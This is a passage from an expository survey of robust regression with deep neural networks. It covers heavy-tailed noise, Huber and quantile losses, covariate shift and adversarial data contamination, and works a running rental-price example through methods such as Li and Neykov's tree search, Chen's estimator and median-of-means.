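and both terms then equal $V^{(p-1)/(2p-1)}$. With two moments this is $V^{1/3}$, compared with $V^{1/4}$ for least squares. Under sub-Gaussian noise, whose tails are at least as thin as those of some Gaussian, least squares achieves $V^{1/2}$. Huber loss can match that because the bias then falls exponentially in τ², and a threshold of order $\sqrt{\ln n}$ is enough.

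The size of the network still has to be chosen. Fan and colleagues assume that $f_0$ is a composition of simpler functions, each with β derivatives (roughly) and t inputs. The intrinsic smoothness γ is the smallest ratio β/t among them. If the rent comes from a chain of steps that each combine two numbers through a twice-differentiable function, γ is 1 however many features there are. The approximation error is then about $(WL)^{-2\gamma}$, and balancing it against the other terms gives an L2 error of

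$$n^{-\gamma\nu/(2\gamma+\nu)},$$

where ν is 1 − 1/(2p−1) for tuned Huber loss, 1 − 1/p for least squares, and 1 for sub-Gaussian noise.

For p = 2 and γ = 1, the tuned Huber network has WL = $n^{1/8}$ and τ = $n^{1/4}$. At n = 1,000,000, these are about 5.6 and 32, in units where the noise has variance 1. The bias, statistical error and approximation error all equal 0.032. The table gives the rates and their values at this n, without constants or logarithms.

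| Setting | Tuned Huber | Least squares | Sub-Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 2, γ = 1 | $n^{-1/4}$: 0.032 | $n^{-1/5}$: 0.063 | $n^{-1/3}$: 0.010 |
| p = 4, γ = 1 | $n^{-3/10}$: 0.016 | $n^{-3/11}$: 0.023 | $n^{-1/3}$: 0.010 |
| p = 2, γ = 0.2 | $n^{-1/8}$: 0.18 | $n^{-1/9}$: 0.22 | $n^{-1/7}$: 0.14 |

In the first row, halving the error takes 16 times as many examples with Huber loss, 32 times as many with least squares and 8 times as many under sub-Gaussian noise. The last row describes a function of ten features with two derivatives and no simpler structure. In that row, the dimension affects the number of examples needed much more than the choice of loss does.

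The office knows neither p nor γ, so it will probably miss the best τ. Suppose it keeps the network from the first row. If τ is ten times too small, the bias can reach 0.32, ten times the tuned error. If τ is ten times too large, τ exceeds the ceiling (about 178 here) and the error is 0.075, a little over twice the tuned value. So when the noise may be badly skewed, setting τ too high is safer than setting it too low.

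### Fitting outliers with spikes

The lower bound uses a case in which the true function is zero and the noise is almost always zero too. With WL = 10, n = one million and p = 2, about 100 randomly chosen examples have noise of +100 or −100, which gives the noise a second moment of exactly 1. Outputs may not exceed 1 in absolute value.

Suppose a network jumps to +1 or −1 at each outlier, matching the sign of the noise, and equals 0.14 everywhere else. Each jump reduces the loss r²/2 by 99.5, and together the jumps lower the average training loss by 0.00995. The offset of 0.14 raises it by only about 0.0098, so the network fits the training data better than the true function does, although it is wrong by 0.14 almost everywhere. With Huber loss and τ = 10, each jump reduces the loss by only 10, and the largest offset at which the network still fits better than the true function drops to about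 0.045.

Fan and colleagues prove that ReLU networks can produce such functions. A network of width about W and depth about L can take chosen values of ±1 at about (WL)² suitably separated points and stay constant outside tiny regions. Narrower spikes require only a logarithmic increase in width or depth. A similar construction works in a special case with all weights at most 1, so large weights are not essential.

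A network with the same spikes and no offset would have an even lower training loss, and its L2 error would be close to zero if the spikes were narrow enough. The theorem shows only that some network close to the minimum training loss has a large error, which is enough to match an upper bound that covers every such network. It does not show that the exact minimiser, or the network that gradient descent finds, has an error this large. Fan and colleagues believe that the restriction to near-minimisers is an artefact of their proof.

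A limit on the network's slope would rule out narrow spikes. Least squares over smooth functions, without a network, reaches the sub-Gaussian rate when p is at least 2 + d/β, which is 7 for ten features (d = 10) and two derivatives (β = 2). It is an open question whether networks with bounded slopes can approximate $f_0$ as well as unrestricted ones, and Fan and colleagues know of no efficient way to train under this constraint.

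### Symmetric noise and rare outliers

If the noise is symmetric around zero, clipping removes equal amounts from both sides and causes no bias. A fixed threshold that is still above the lower limit set by M then gives the sub-Gaussian rate $n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+1)}$, and this requires only that the noise have a finite first absolute moment. Symmetry does not help least squares, because the noise in the spike example is already symmetric.

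Clipping the recorded rents instead of the residuals is simpler, and Fan and colleagues expect it to match the Huber rate under skewed noise. But it loses the benefit of symmetry. If the expected rent is 10 and the office clips all records at 12, it reduces higher rents to 12 but leaves equally unusual low ones unchanged.

A moment condition also allows some contamination. Suppose a fraction ε of the noise comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\varepsilon^{-1/p}$ and the rest from a standard Gaussian. The p-th moment stays bounded however small ε is. With p = 2, 1% of the errors can be ten times the usual size, or one in a million can be a thousand times.

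These outliers must still average zero for every set of features, but an adversary's need not. In the earlier example, where the expected rent is 10 and an adversary sets 1% of rents to 1,000, the best constant under Huber loss with τ = 32 is about 10.3. The shift is roughly ετ, or 0.32, which is ten times the tuned error in the table. The shift also grows with n, because the recommended τ grows with n. One-sided contamination therefore calls for a small τ, even though skewed noise calls for a large one.

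### Confidence at every threshold

Below the ceiling in Fan and colleagues' theorem, the probability that the error far exceeds the bound falls exponentially. Above it, the probability of exceeding the bound by a factor $D$ falls only like $D^{-2p}$, so with $p = 2$, reducing the failure probability from 5% to 0.05% multiplies the bound by about 3.2.

Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, removed this change at the ceiling. They first bound the expected size of the largest gap between risk and training loss, using a new inequality for heavy-tailed data. The remaining fluctuation has exponential tails because, for any finite τ, one example can change the excess loss by only a bounded amount. With two finite moments and failure probability t, their bound has the form

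$$\text{approximation}+\text{bias}+\text{statistical error}+C\sqrt{\frac{\tau\ln(2/t)}{n}} .$$

Only the last term depends on t, and the same change from 5% to 0.05% multiplies it by 1.5.

The result holds for all τ above the usual lower limit, but the last term grows with τ. At one million examples and t = 0.05, that term, without the constant C, is about 0.011 for τ = 32 and 0.19 for τ = 10,000. It diverges as τ goes to infinity, so the guarantee does not extend to least squares.

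Ding and colleagues also allow infinite variance, requiring only a finite p-th moment for some p > 1. For p below 2, their statistical error is $\tau/\sqrt{\tilde n}$ up to the ceiling, where $\tilde n$ is approximately 1/V. They conclude that τ should be chosen more cautiously when the variance is infinite.

That conclusion may depend on a loose bound. With p = 1.5 and $\tilde n$ = one million, the ceiling starts near τ = 10,000. As τ increases past this point, the bound drops from about 10 to 0.1, again ignoring constants. Clipped noise has a second moment of at most $v_p\tau^{2-p}$, which grows more slowly than τ, so the earlier comparison of benefits and drawbacks suggests that $\sqrt{\tau/\tilde n}$ is enough here too. If so, the best threshold would be about 1,000 with an error of 0.03, whereas the published bound gives a threshold of 100 and an error of 0.1.

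### Quantiles without moments

A different way to avoid moment conditions is to change the target. Quantile regression predicts the value that the response falls below with a chosen probability q, given the features. Its loss is

$$\rho_q(r)=r\big(q-\mathbf 1\{r<0\}\big),$$

which for q = 1/2 is half the absolute loss, so the target is the median. Earlier work on deep quantile regression includes a 2022 paper by Padilla and colleagues. According to Ding and colleagues, earlier results often gave only asymptotic rates or bounds on the expected error, and some needed moments of the response.

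Their own theorem bounds the L2 distance from the true quantile function, with probability at least 1 − t, by the approximation error plus a term of order $\sqrt{\ln(2/t)/\tilde n}$. The bound allows Cauchy noise and, for γ = 1, leads to the sub-Gaussian rate $n^{-1/3}$.

The theorem replaces moment assumptions with the assumption that the response, given the features, has a bounded density that stays above a positive constant near the target quantile. Without the lower bound, the quantile may not be unique. If half of similar flats rent for 9 and half for 11, every value from 9 to 11 is a median. With skewed noise, the median also differs from the expected rent, and more data will not remove the difference. For example, if 95% of flats rent for 100 euros below the mean, the median is also 100 euros below the mean.

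### Error at every input

A small L2 error still permits large errors on rare flats. A bound on the uniform error, the largest error at any input, would rule these out. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that ReLU networks can have a large uniform error even with clean data. Its lower bound for least squares is of order $n^{-1/(d+1)}$ when the features are uniformly distributed, the noise lies between −1 and 1, and the networks have bounded weights and slopes and a width and depth within a certain range.

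For ten features and one million examples this is 0.28, ignoring constants. If $f_0$ has ten derivatives, the L2 error of the same kind of network can fall to about 0.01. The two figures are compatible because an error of height $h$ with bounded slope can occupy a region of radius about $h$, whose volume in ten dimensions is of order $h^{10}$. With more bounded derivatives, a high peak must spread over a larger region and contribute more to the L2 error.

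This is why one would replace ReLU with a smooth activation such as SiLU, x/(1+e^{−x}). The resulting bound for Huber regression has the same components as the L2 bound for ReLU networks, raised to a power just below 1. For least squares with very light-tailed noise, the rate is close to $n^{-\gamma/(2\gamma+2)}$, or about 0.03 at one million examples with γ = 1. A similar result for quantile regression again requires no moment assumptions.

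The assumptions are stronger than before. The density of the features must lie between two positive constants, and the derivatives of every order must satisfy a common set of bounds for all networks in the class. The best approximating network must also belong to this class, although the supporting theorem bounds its derivatives only on most of the input space. Ordinary training does not enforce these bounds. The effective sample size also falls to $n/(L^4W^6)$, which must be at least 1 for the Huber regression theorem to apply.

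In simulations with eight features and symmetric Student t noise, Ding and colleagues used networks of width and depth 4 and at most 2,048 examples. For networks of this size, $L^4W^6$ is about a million, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. With two degrees of freedom, τ = 1 and 2,048 examples, the largest error over 10,000 test points averaged 1.63 for ReLU, 1.30 for SiLU and 1.11 for SiLU with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. The L2 errors were 0.35, 0.29 and 0.24. But with 512 or 1,024 examples, the plain SiLU network had a larger L2 error than the ReLU network.

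The results changed little for thresholds between 0.25 and 2, but all three networks did worse at τ = 4. Small thresholds should work well when noise is symmetric, but the theorem does not cover them. The target function reaches about 3.9, which puts the theorem's lower limit on τ above 15.

### Dependent data from a different market

The housing office may also train on rents from the city centre and then use the network in the suburbs. Under covariate shift, the features have a different distribution at deployment, but the relation between features and rent stays the same. *Adaptive deep nonparametric regression from dependent data under covariate shift* (Kengne and Mossa Ockegna, 2026) studies Huber and quantile regression in this setting, with observations that may depend on one another.

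The Huber results assume symmetric noise with a finite first absolute moment and use a fixed, sufficiently large τ, which does not have to be tuned to control bias. The quantile results use a density condition like the one above. For both losses, averages of bounded functions of the data must concentrate as if there were φ(n) independent examples. Several common time-series models satisfy this with $\varphi(n)=n/(\ln n)^{\nu_0}$ for some $\nu_0\ge0$. If $\nu_0=2$, a million observations count as about 5,200 independent ones, compared with 353 in the worked example for Kengne and Wade's earlier bound.

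Let $r(x)$ be the density of the features at deployment divided by their density in training. If $r$ is bounded and $f_0$ has smoothness $s$, the $L_2$ error on the new market is about $\varphi(n)^{-s/(2s+d)}$, up to logarithms. This is the usual rate with $\varphi(n)$ in place of $n$, and it holds even if training does not correct for the shift. The bound on $r$ means that no type of flat can be vastly more common in the suburbs than in the training data.

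When r is unbounded, Kengne and Mossa Ockegna weight each training loss by r, cut off at a level that grows with the sample. If r has a finite moment of order 1 + δ under the training distribution, the exponent in the rate shrinks by the factor δ/(1+δ). With s = d = 2, δ = 1 and φ(n) = one million, the error rises from 0.01 to 0.1. They present weighting as the remedy for the slower rate of unweighted training, but their bounds do not establish an advantage. The network's error is bounded, so Hölder's inequality gives

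$$E[r(X)(\hat f(X)-f_0(X))^2]\le C\,\Big(E[(\hat f(X)-f_0(X))^2]\Big)^{\delta/(1+\delta)},$$

with both expectations over the training distribution. The left side is the squared error on the new market, so unweighted training achieves the same rate under the same moment condition.

The office will rarely know the density ratio r, so the proposed method estimates it with a second network. This network is trained on unlabelled flats from both markets, and these flats must be independent of the labelled training data. Training looks for the function u that minimises the average of u²/2 over the training market minus the average of u over the new market, plus a penalty on the number of large weights. Without the penalty, the expected value of this objective equals half the mean squared distance between u and r plus a constant, so minimising it estimates r without estimating either density separately.

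## When an adversary replaces a fraction of the data

The moment conditions of the previous two sections allow outliers only if their second moment is modest or if they average to zero. An adversary's outliers need not satisfy either condition. A Lipschitz loss still gives some protection if the network's predictions are capped.

### From corrupted risk to clean risk

Suppose the loss is λ-Lipschitz and every network in the class predicts between −M and M. Let f\* be the network with the smallest clean risk. Under Huber contamination, the excess risk of a network f over f\* on the corrupted distribution splits into two parts:

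$$\bar R(f)-\bar R(f^*)=(1-\varepsilon)\big[R(f)-R(f^*)\big]+\varepsilon\big[R_Q(f)-R_Q(f^*)\big].$$

Here $\bar R$ is the corrupted risk, R the clean risk and $R_Q$ the risk on the adversary's examples alone. Two predictions differ by at most 2M, so the last bracket is at least −2λM, however wild the planted rents are. Rearranging gives

$$\text{clean excess risk}\le\frac{\text{corrupted excess risk}+2\varepsilon\lambda M}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

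Suppose the housing office subtracts 1,000 euros from every rent and caps predictions at 500 euros on either side, so M = 5. With absolute loss and ε = 0.05, a corrupted excess risk of 10 euros guarantees a clean excess risk of at most 63 euros. With unlimited data the corrupted excess risk can fall to zero, but the upper bound on the clean excess risk never drops below 53 euros.

An example shows that this floor is real. Suppose studios make up 5.2% of the market and all rent for exactly 500 euros. The adversary adds fake studios at 1,500 euros until they make up 5% of the data. Real studios are now 4.94% of the data, so the fakes outnumber them, and predicting 1,500 for every studio minimises the absolute loss. The excess risk on clean data is 0.052 × 1,000 = 52 euros.

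A strong adversary also removes good examples. Each replacement can change the difference between the losses of f and f\* by up to 4λM, so the trained network's excess loss on the original clean sample is at most 4ελM. Adding this to the cancellation bound for Lipschitz losses gives, with probability at least 1 − t,

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le4\varepsilon\lambda M+2\lambda\,\mathfrak R_n+4\lambda M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/t)}{2n}} .$$

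The floor rises to 100 euros in the example, but the bound now covers an adversary who reads the sample first.

### When only the rents are corrupted

The office may care more about the squared distance from the true expected rent. To get there from excess risk, the loss needs curvature, meaning that for some constant A,

$$\|f-f^*\|^2\le A\,\big[R(f)-R(f^*)\big].$$

*Robust high dimensional learning for Lipschitz and convex losses* (Chinot, Lecué and Lerasle, 2019) uses a local Bernstein condition, which only has to hold at a certain distance from f\*. For absolute loss, Gaussian noise with standard deviation 200 euros and M = 5, the condition holds throughout the class with A ≈ 11.9, if the class contains $f_0$. The transfer inequality then gives a bound on the squared distance with a floor of order ε.

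The floor drops to order ε² if the adversary can change only rents and cannot choose which flats to target. The derivation is elementary and does not come from a published paper. Suppose every flat, whatever its features, has the same probability ε of receiving an arbitrary rent. The corrupted examples then have the same distribution of features as the clean ones, and the last bracket in the decomposition is at least $-\lambda E|f(X)-f^*(X)|$, which is at least $-\lambda\|f-f^*\|$. If f does as well as f\* on the corrupted distribution, it follows that

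$$\frac{1-\varepsilon}{A}\,\|f-f^*\|^2\le\varepsilon\lambda\,\|f-f^*\|\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|f-f^*\|\le\frac{A\lambda\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The adversary's influence now shrinks as the network approaches f\*. The table gives the resulting limits on the root-mean-square distance with unlimited data.

| Corrupted share | Features and rents | Rents only |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 250 euros | 63 euros |
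| 1% | 110 euros | 12 euros |

Chinot (2019), in *ERM and RERM are optimal estimators for regression problems*, proves a finite-sample result of the same form for convex Lipschitz losses. Corrupting k responses raises the bound on a method's L2 error from $r_n$ to $r_n+A\lambda k/n$. This is the minimax rate whenever $r_n$ is the minimax rate for clean data.

Corrupted features are harder to handle. In their paper on high-dimensional learning, Chinot and two co-authors warn that minimising the average loss generally performs poorly when features are corrupted, and they replace the average with a median-of-means criterion. Their theory includes classes such as all linear functions, where predictions have no cap M and the transfer inequality gives no protection.

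### What no method can distinguish

Some of this damage is unavoidable. Suppose two possible markets have different expected rents, $f_0$ and $f_1$, but the adversary can make their training data look the same. Any method then produces the same network in both markets, so the network's error in at least one of them is at least half the distance between $f_0$ and $f_1$.

A Huber adversary can make the two training distributions identical exactly when the total variation distance between the clean distributions is at most ε/(1−ε). In each market, the adversary adds examples where the other market's density is higher, so both training distributions become proportional to the larger of the two densities at each point.

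If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and expected rents in the two markets differ by a constant Δ, the total variation distance is 2Φ(Δ/2σ) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At ε = 0.01 the adversary can hide a difference of Δ = 0.0253σ, or 5 euros when σ is 200 euros. So no method can guarantee an error below 2.5 euros, even with unlimited data. Corruption moves the median of a Gaussian by at most 2.5 euros, so no method can improve on the median's guarantee in this case. The squared error is about 1.6ε²σ², the same order in ε as the upper bound for corrupted rents.

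If we assume only that the noise has finite variance, the adversary can hide a much larger change in the mean. In one market, every flat rents for 1,000 euros. In a second, 1% of flats rent for 3,000 euros and the rest for 1,000, so the mean is 1,020 euros and the standard deviation is about 200. The adversary adds 1% of fake flats at 3,000 euros to the first market and 1% at 1,000 euros to the second. The office sees the same data in both cases, so its estimate of the mean must be wrong by at least 10 euros in one of them.

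The square of the unavoidable error is now about εσ²/4, so cutting ε by a factor of 100 reduces the error tenfold, compared with a hundredfold under Gaussian noise. This limit applies only to estimating the mean, since the median is 1,000 euros in both markets.

This also explains the conflict over the Huber threshold τ. One-sided contamination shifts a constant prediction by about ετ, while skewed noise can bias it by up to about σ²/τ. These errors are equal when τ = σ/√ε, and each is then about σ√ε. So for a constant prediction, Huber loss with this threshold achieves error of the best possible order.

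A network gives the adversary more options, because all the fakes can target one type of flat. Suppose studios are 2% of the market and rent for 500 euros, and the adversary replaces 1% of the data with fake studios at enormous rents. With σ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the threshold is τ = 20. The fakes push the prediction for studios to the 1,500-euro cap, which gives a root-mean-square error of 140 euros over the whole market. In general, the squared error from this attack is of order ετM, which becomes order √ε at the threshold above.

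Li and Neykov give an example in which the floor is of order ε even under Gaussian noise. In a rental-market version, one type of flat accounts for 0.5% of listings, or about 50 of the 10,000 records. A strong adversary who can change 100 records overwrites every rent of that type with the same value. If the true expected rent for the type is either 500 or 1,500 euros, the office's estimate will be off by at least 500 euros in one of the two cases. With rents in hundreds of euros, the squared error averaged over the market is then at least 0.005 × 5² = 0.125, a root-mean-square error of 35 euros. The adversary changed only rents but chose which ones, so the derivation of the ε² floor does not apply.

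In *Adversarial Robustness of Nonparametric Regression*, Moradi, Akbarinodehi and Maddah-Ali (2025) found that even for smooth functions, those with square-integrable second derivatives, no estimator can guarantee a vanishing error when an adversary corrupts a constant fraction of the data. They also showed that a suitably regularised smoothing spline, a classical curve-fitting method, is optimal in the number of corrupted examples it can tolerate.

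### A method that reaches the limit

Li and Neykov's main result is a method that matches these limits under strong contamination, up to constant or logarithmic factors. It applies to star-shaped classes, which contain a central function and the whole line segment from it to every other member. These include all convex classes and some that are not convex.

Their rates combine corruption with a critical radius η\*, which measures the difficulty of the clean problem. To find it, count how many functions fit inside a ball of radius η in the class while staying at least a fixed fraction of η apart. The critical radius is the largest η for which nη² is at most the logarithm of this number. The minimax squared error is then of order

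$$\max\{(\eta^*)^2,\ \varepsilon\}$$

when the noise has a bounded variance given the features. If the noise and the differences between functions in the class are both sub-Gaussian, ε drops to a term between ε² and ε² ln²(e/ε). Both rates are capped at the squared diameter of the class.

The logarithm matters at realistic levels of corruption. Ignoring constants, the sub-Gaussian upper bound is 0.040 at ε = 0.05, barely below ε, and 0.0031 at ε = 0.01, about a third of ε.

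The method searches a tree of candidate functions. It starts at an arbitrary member of the class and moves at each level to one of several nearby candidates, halving the search radius each time. To compare candidates f and g, it computes for every example

$$Z_{f,g}=\frac{(Y-f(X))^2-(Y-g(X))^2}{\|f-g\|} .$$

A positive average favours g. A few corrupted examples could dominate an ordinary average, so the method uses half the sample to set a lower and an upper cut-off, clips the values from the other half at these cut-offs, and averages the clipped values. The cut-offs clip at least a fraction 8ε at each end, which is 8% when ε = 0.01.

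For each candidate, the method then finds the most distant rival that beats it, ignoring rivals too close to compare reliably. It chooses the candidate with the smallest such distance. The search stops when the radius approaches the statistical error or the level that corruption can hide.

The two rates differ because corruption can shift the clipped average by different amounts. With finite variance, the shift can be of order √ε. If g is within δ of the truth and f is several times farther away, the true mean of Z is at least of order δ, so comparisons remain reliable until δ falls to about √ε. Under the sub-Gaussian conditions, the shift is only of order ε ln(e/ε), so the search can continue to a smaller radius.

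The variance must be bounded for each set of features, not just on average. Li and Neykov show that if noise can concentrate on a rare type of flat, the squared error can be of order σ/√n even when the data are clean. Their example is a class of step functions for which the critical radius would suggest an error of at most ln(n)/n.

To run the search, the office would need an upper bound on ε and a way to compute distances between functions over the clean market. It is enough to know these distances to within constant factors. Estimating them from the training features is risky because the adversary may have corrupted those too. Li and Neykov leave this problem open.

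They also acknowledge that the computation can be prohibitive. For functions of ten features with two derivatives, there are about $e^{100{,}000}$ candidates at a tenth of the class's radius, ignoring constants. The guarantee is also loose. With the constants in the finite-variance proof, the bound can be smaller than the class's diameter only if fewer than one example in 2.8 million is corrupt.

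### Whether ReLU networks qualify

Norm-bounded ReLU classes meet the conditions of Li and Neykov's finite-variance theorem, although their paper does not discuss neural networks. Multiplying the last layer's weights and bias by a number between 0 and 1 scales the output without increasing any norm, so the class is star-shaped around the zero function. The class is generally not convex, because averaging two networks may require a wider one.

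The theorem also limits the higher moments of differences between functions. If the inputs are bounded and the weights capped, outputs lie between −M and M for some M, and for every integer q ≥ 2

$$E|f(X)-g(X)|^{2q}\le(4M^2)^{q-1}\|f-g\|^2 ,$$

which is enough. The remaining requirement is that the true function $f_0$ belongs to the class. Li and Neykov's bound has no approximation term, so it does not apply if a network can only come close to $f_0$.

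The sub-Gaussian theorem does not apply here because it requires the fourth-moment norm of f − g to be at most a fixed multiple of its L2 norm for every pair f, g in the class. For example, if a feature $x_1$ is uniform on [0, 1], the network $\rho(x_1-(1-s))$ is zero except on the top fraction s of the range. Its fourth-moment norm is about $1.16\,s^{-1/4}$ times its L2 norm, which grows without limit as s shrinks. Removing the biases does not help, because the ratio is also unbounded for $\rho(sx_1-x_2)$ when the features are independent and uniform.

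So the published ε² guarantee does not cover ReLU networks, even with Gaussian noise. For networks steep enough to treat 0.5% of flats as a separate type, the attack on that type shows the floor is of order ε. It is unclear whether networks with a fixed limit on their slopes can do better.

### When corruption outweighs sampling error

Li and Neykov also work out the rate for a Hölder class of smoothness β. With finite-variance noise, the squared error is of order

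$$\max\{n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)},\ \varepsilon\}.$$

The statistical part equals $n^{-1/2}$ when d = 2β, for example with four features and two derivatives. Ignoring constants, corruption then dominates once ε exceeds $n^{-1/2}$, which is 1% of the data at n = 10,000 and 0.1% at n = 1,000,000. Above that threshold, collecting more data with the same corrupted share does not improve the rate.

With all ten rental features and two derivatives, the statistical part at n = 10,000 is about 0.072. Corruption would have to exceed 7% to dominate, and that threshold is high only because the error on clean data is already so large.

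Gaussian noise helps less than the ε² rate suggests. Li and Neykov point out that Hölder classes fail the sub-Gaussian condition, and they do not determine the minimax rate when the noise is Gaussian. The two-market argument gives a partial answer. Let $f_0$ be zero and let $f_1$ be a bump of width s and height $s^\beta$, which occupies a volume of order $s^d$. The total variation distance between the two data distributions is then at most of order $s^{\beta+d}$, so a Huber adversary can hide the bump when $s^{\beta+d}$ is about ε. The squared distance between the functions is of order

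$$s^{2\beta+d}=\varepsilon^{(2\beta+d)/(\beta+d)} .$$

For d = 2β, the floor is therefore at least of order $\varepsilon^{4/3}$. In that case, corruption dominates once ε exceeds $n^{-3/8}$, which is 3.2% at n = 10,000. With ten features and two derivatives, the floor is at least of order $\varepsilon^{7/6}$, which is close to ε.

Li and Neykov cite a bound that Gao proved in 2020 for a Sobolev class with one feature, Gaussian noise and Huber contamination. Its contamination term is of order ε². The same argument gives a lower bound larger than ε² for that class if the adversary can choose the features of the added examples. The two results are compatible only if Gao's bound relies on some further restriction.

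### Comparing distributions instead of residuals

In *Robust Nonparametric Regression Based on Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, Chen (2023) developed a general regression method and applied it to ReLU networks. The method compares the full distribution of rents that each network implies, instead of using a loss on residuals. For a flat with features x, a network f implies a Gaussian distribution with mean f(x) and a known standard deviation σ. The error is the total variation distance between this distribution and the true one, averaged over flats, and lies between 0 and 1.

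The method tests a network f against a rival g with the statistic

$$t_{f,g}(x,y)=\mathbf 1\{y\text{ is closer to }g(x)\text{ than to }f(x)\}-\Phi\Big(-\frac{|f(x)-g(x)|}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

which is zero where the two predictions agree. The subtracted term is the probability that the rent falls closer to g(x) when f is correct. For example, suppose f predicts 1,000 euros, g predicts 1,200 and σ is 200. A rent of 1,300 contributes 0.69 in favour of g, while a rent of 900 contributes −0.31. A planted rent of a million euros also contributes 0.69, the same as the rent of 1,300.

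The statistic averages zero if f is correct, and if g is correct it averages the total variation distance between the two predictions' distributions, here 0.38. Its sum over the sample is the evidence for g against f. The method scores each network by the strongest evidence for any other network in the class against it, and selects a network whose score is as low as possible.

Write $\ell(f)$ for the error of network f. Leaving out a small term for imperfect minimisation, Chen's bound on the selected network is, with probability at least $1-e^{-u}$,

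$$\ell(\hat f)\le3\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\ell(f)+291.2\sqrt{\frac Vn}+14573.4\,\frac Vn+\sqrt{\frac{8(u+\ln2)}{n}} ,$$

where V is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of the capacity of the class. The first term covers every kind of mismatch between the model and the data. If a network in the class is correct and a Huber adversary contaminates a fraction ε of the data, that term is at most 3ε. Chen concludes that performance stays stable as long as ε is small compared with √(V/n).

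On clean data with a Hölder target, the method's error is of order $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, and Chen proves that this is the minimax rate for uniformly distributed features. But the numerical constants are large. Chen's formula allows V to be about 2.1 million for the rental network. The bound drops below 1, the largest possible error, only with data on more than 230 billion flats.

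Chen averages the error over the features in the training data, including any the adversary planted. Clean flats make up a fraction 1 − ε of that average, so the error on the clean market is at most 1/(1 − ε) times the average. Chen's theorem requires independent examples, which excludes a strong adversary, but the proof extends to that case because replacing one example changes the statistic by at most 1.5. If a network in the class is correct, its total variation distance from the selected network then increases by at most 3ε.

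Translating the result into euros takes more care than Chen's paper suggests. Chen states that the total variation error is at least

$$0.78\min\Big\{\frac{E|f(X)-f_0(X)|}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma},\,1\Big\}.$$

The stated lower limit on the total variation error holds for a single flat but can fail after averaging over flats. Suppose a network is wrong by 1,000 euros on 0.1% of flats and correct on the rest, with σ = 200 euros. The average total variation error is then 0.00099, which is below the stated limit of 0.00156.

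Capping the predictions fixes the argument. With M = 5 and σ = 2, each unit of total variation error corresponds to at most 10.13 units of average absolute error. With ε = 0.01 and unlimited data, Chen's theorem then limits the average absolute error on clean flats to 20 euros. The total variation bound does not depend on the size of the network's outputs, but this figure does depend on the cap.

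Chen also compares the method with ρ-estimators, an earlier family of robust methods whose guarantees use the Hellinger distance instead of total variation. Contaminating 1% of the data changes the distribution by at most 0.01 in total variation but by as much as 0.07 in Hellinger distance, so the guarantee for Chen's method is stronger under contamination. But the comparison is between two upper bounds, so it does not prove that ρ-estimators perform worse.

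The guarantee relies on Gaussian noise with a known σ, which is a practical weakness. If the office assumes a standard deviation of 200 euros and the true value is 400, even the correct regression function has a total variation error of 0.32. Three times that is 0.97, and total variation cannot exceed 1, so the guarantee is almost useless even before any corruption or sampling error. Heavy-tailed noise adds a similar term that more data cannot remove.

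The method is also hard to compute. Scoring one network requires a search over all rival networks, and selecting the best one requires repeating that search for every candidate. The part of the statistic that depends on the observed rent is a step function, so it gives no useful gradient for adjusting the weights. Chen provides no training algorithm and reports no experiments.

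## Training objectives that discount suspicious data

The methods of Chen and of Li and Neykov have strong guarantees, but nobody can run them on a network of realistic size. Three other approaches need little more than ordinary gradient steps. Each changes the training objective so that suspicious examples count for less, but has a weaker guarantee for neural networks.

### Median of means

A median-of-means comparison splits the data into K equal blocks, averages within each block and takes the median of the K averages. Suppose the housing office has nine flats, one with a mistyped rent, and wants to choose between predicting a rent of 10 or 20 for every flat. For each block, it averages the squared loss from predicting 10 minus the squared loss from predicting 20, so a negative average favours 10.

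| Block | Rents | Average loss difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9, 10, 11 | −100 |
| 2 | 10, 11, 12 | −80 |
| 3 | 9, 11, 1,000 | 6,500 |

The median is −80, which correctly favours 10. The average over all nine flats is about 2,107, which favours 20.

A second mistyped rent in block 1 or 2 would spoil two of the three averages, and the median could then take any value. In general, k corrupted examples can spoil up to k blocks. If the number of blocks K is greater than 2k, most blocks are clean and the median lies between the smallest and largest clean averages. When a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted, this condition limits blocks to fewer than 1/(2ε) examples each. However many flats the office has, that is fewer than 50 per block with 1% corruption and fewer than two with 25%.

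To train a model, one looks for the f that does best against its strongest rival g:

$$\hat f\in\arg\min_{f}\,\max_{g}\,D(f,g),$$

where D(f, g) is the median of the block averages of f's loss minus g's loss. Suppose D(f, g) is within U of the true difference in clean risk for every pair. If f\* has the smallest clean risk, then

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le D(\hat f,f^*)+U\le\max_g D(f^*,g)+U\le 2U .$$

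The middle step holds because $\hat f$ minimizes the worst case, and the last step holds because $f^*$ minimizes the clean risk.

Chinot and colleagues prove a sharper bound for a version with a norm penalty. With k outliers and K ≥ 7k/3 blocks, the squared L2 error is at most the larger of a complexity term and a constant times K/n, except with a probability that falls exponentially in K. The outliers may have arbitrary features and responses. If K is proportional to k, they contribute error of order ε, which matches the order of the lower bound for an adversary who can alter features. The result bounds clean error, but it applies to the exact min-max solution and requires a convex Lipschitz loss and a convex class of functions. The convex class requirement generally rules out ReLU networks of a fixed size.

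### DeepMoM

*DeepMoM* (Huang and Lederer, 2021) applies the min-max objective to neural networks, with squared loss for regression and cross-entropy for classification. Its algorithm trains two networks together. At each step it draws a random batch, splits it into blocks and finds the block with the median difference in loss between the two networks. The first network takes a gradient step on that block, and the second does the same after a new comparison.

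In the toy example, block 2 is the median block. A step on this block with a learning rate of 0.1 moves the first network's prediction from 10 to 10.2 and the second's from 20 to 18.2. A step on all nine flats would have moved the first prediction from 10 to about 32. But if the two networks ever become identical, every difference is zero and the comparison no longer identifies the outlier's block.

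The printed algorithm has a sign error. It subtracts the gradient of the objective in both updates, which would make the second network worse. The accompanying text correctly describes gradient descent for the first network and gradient ascent for the second.

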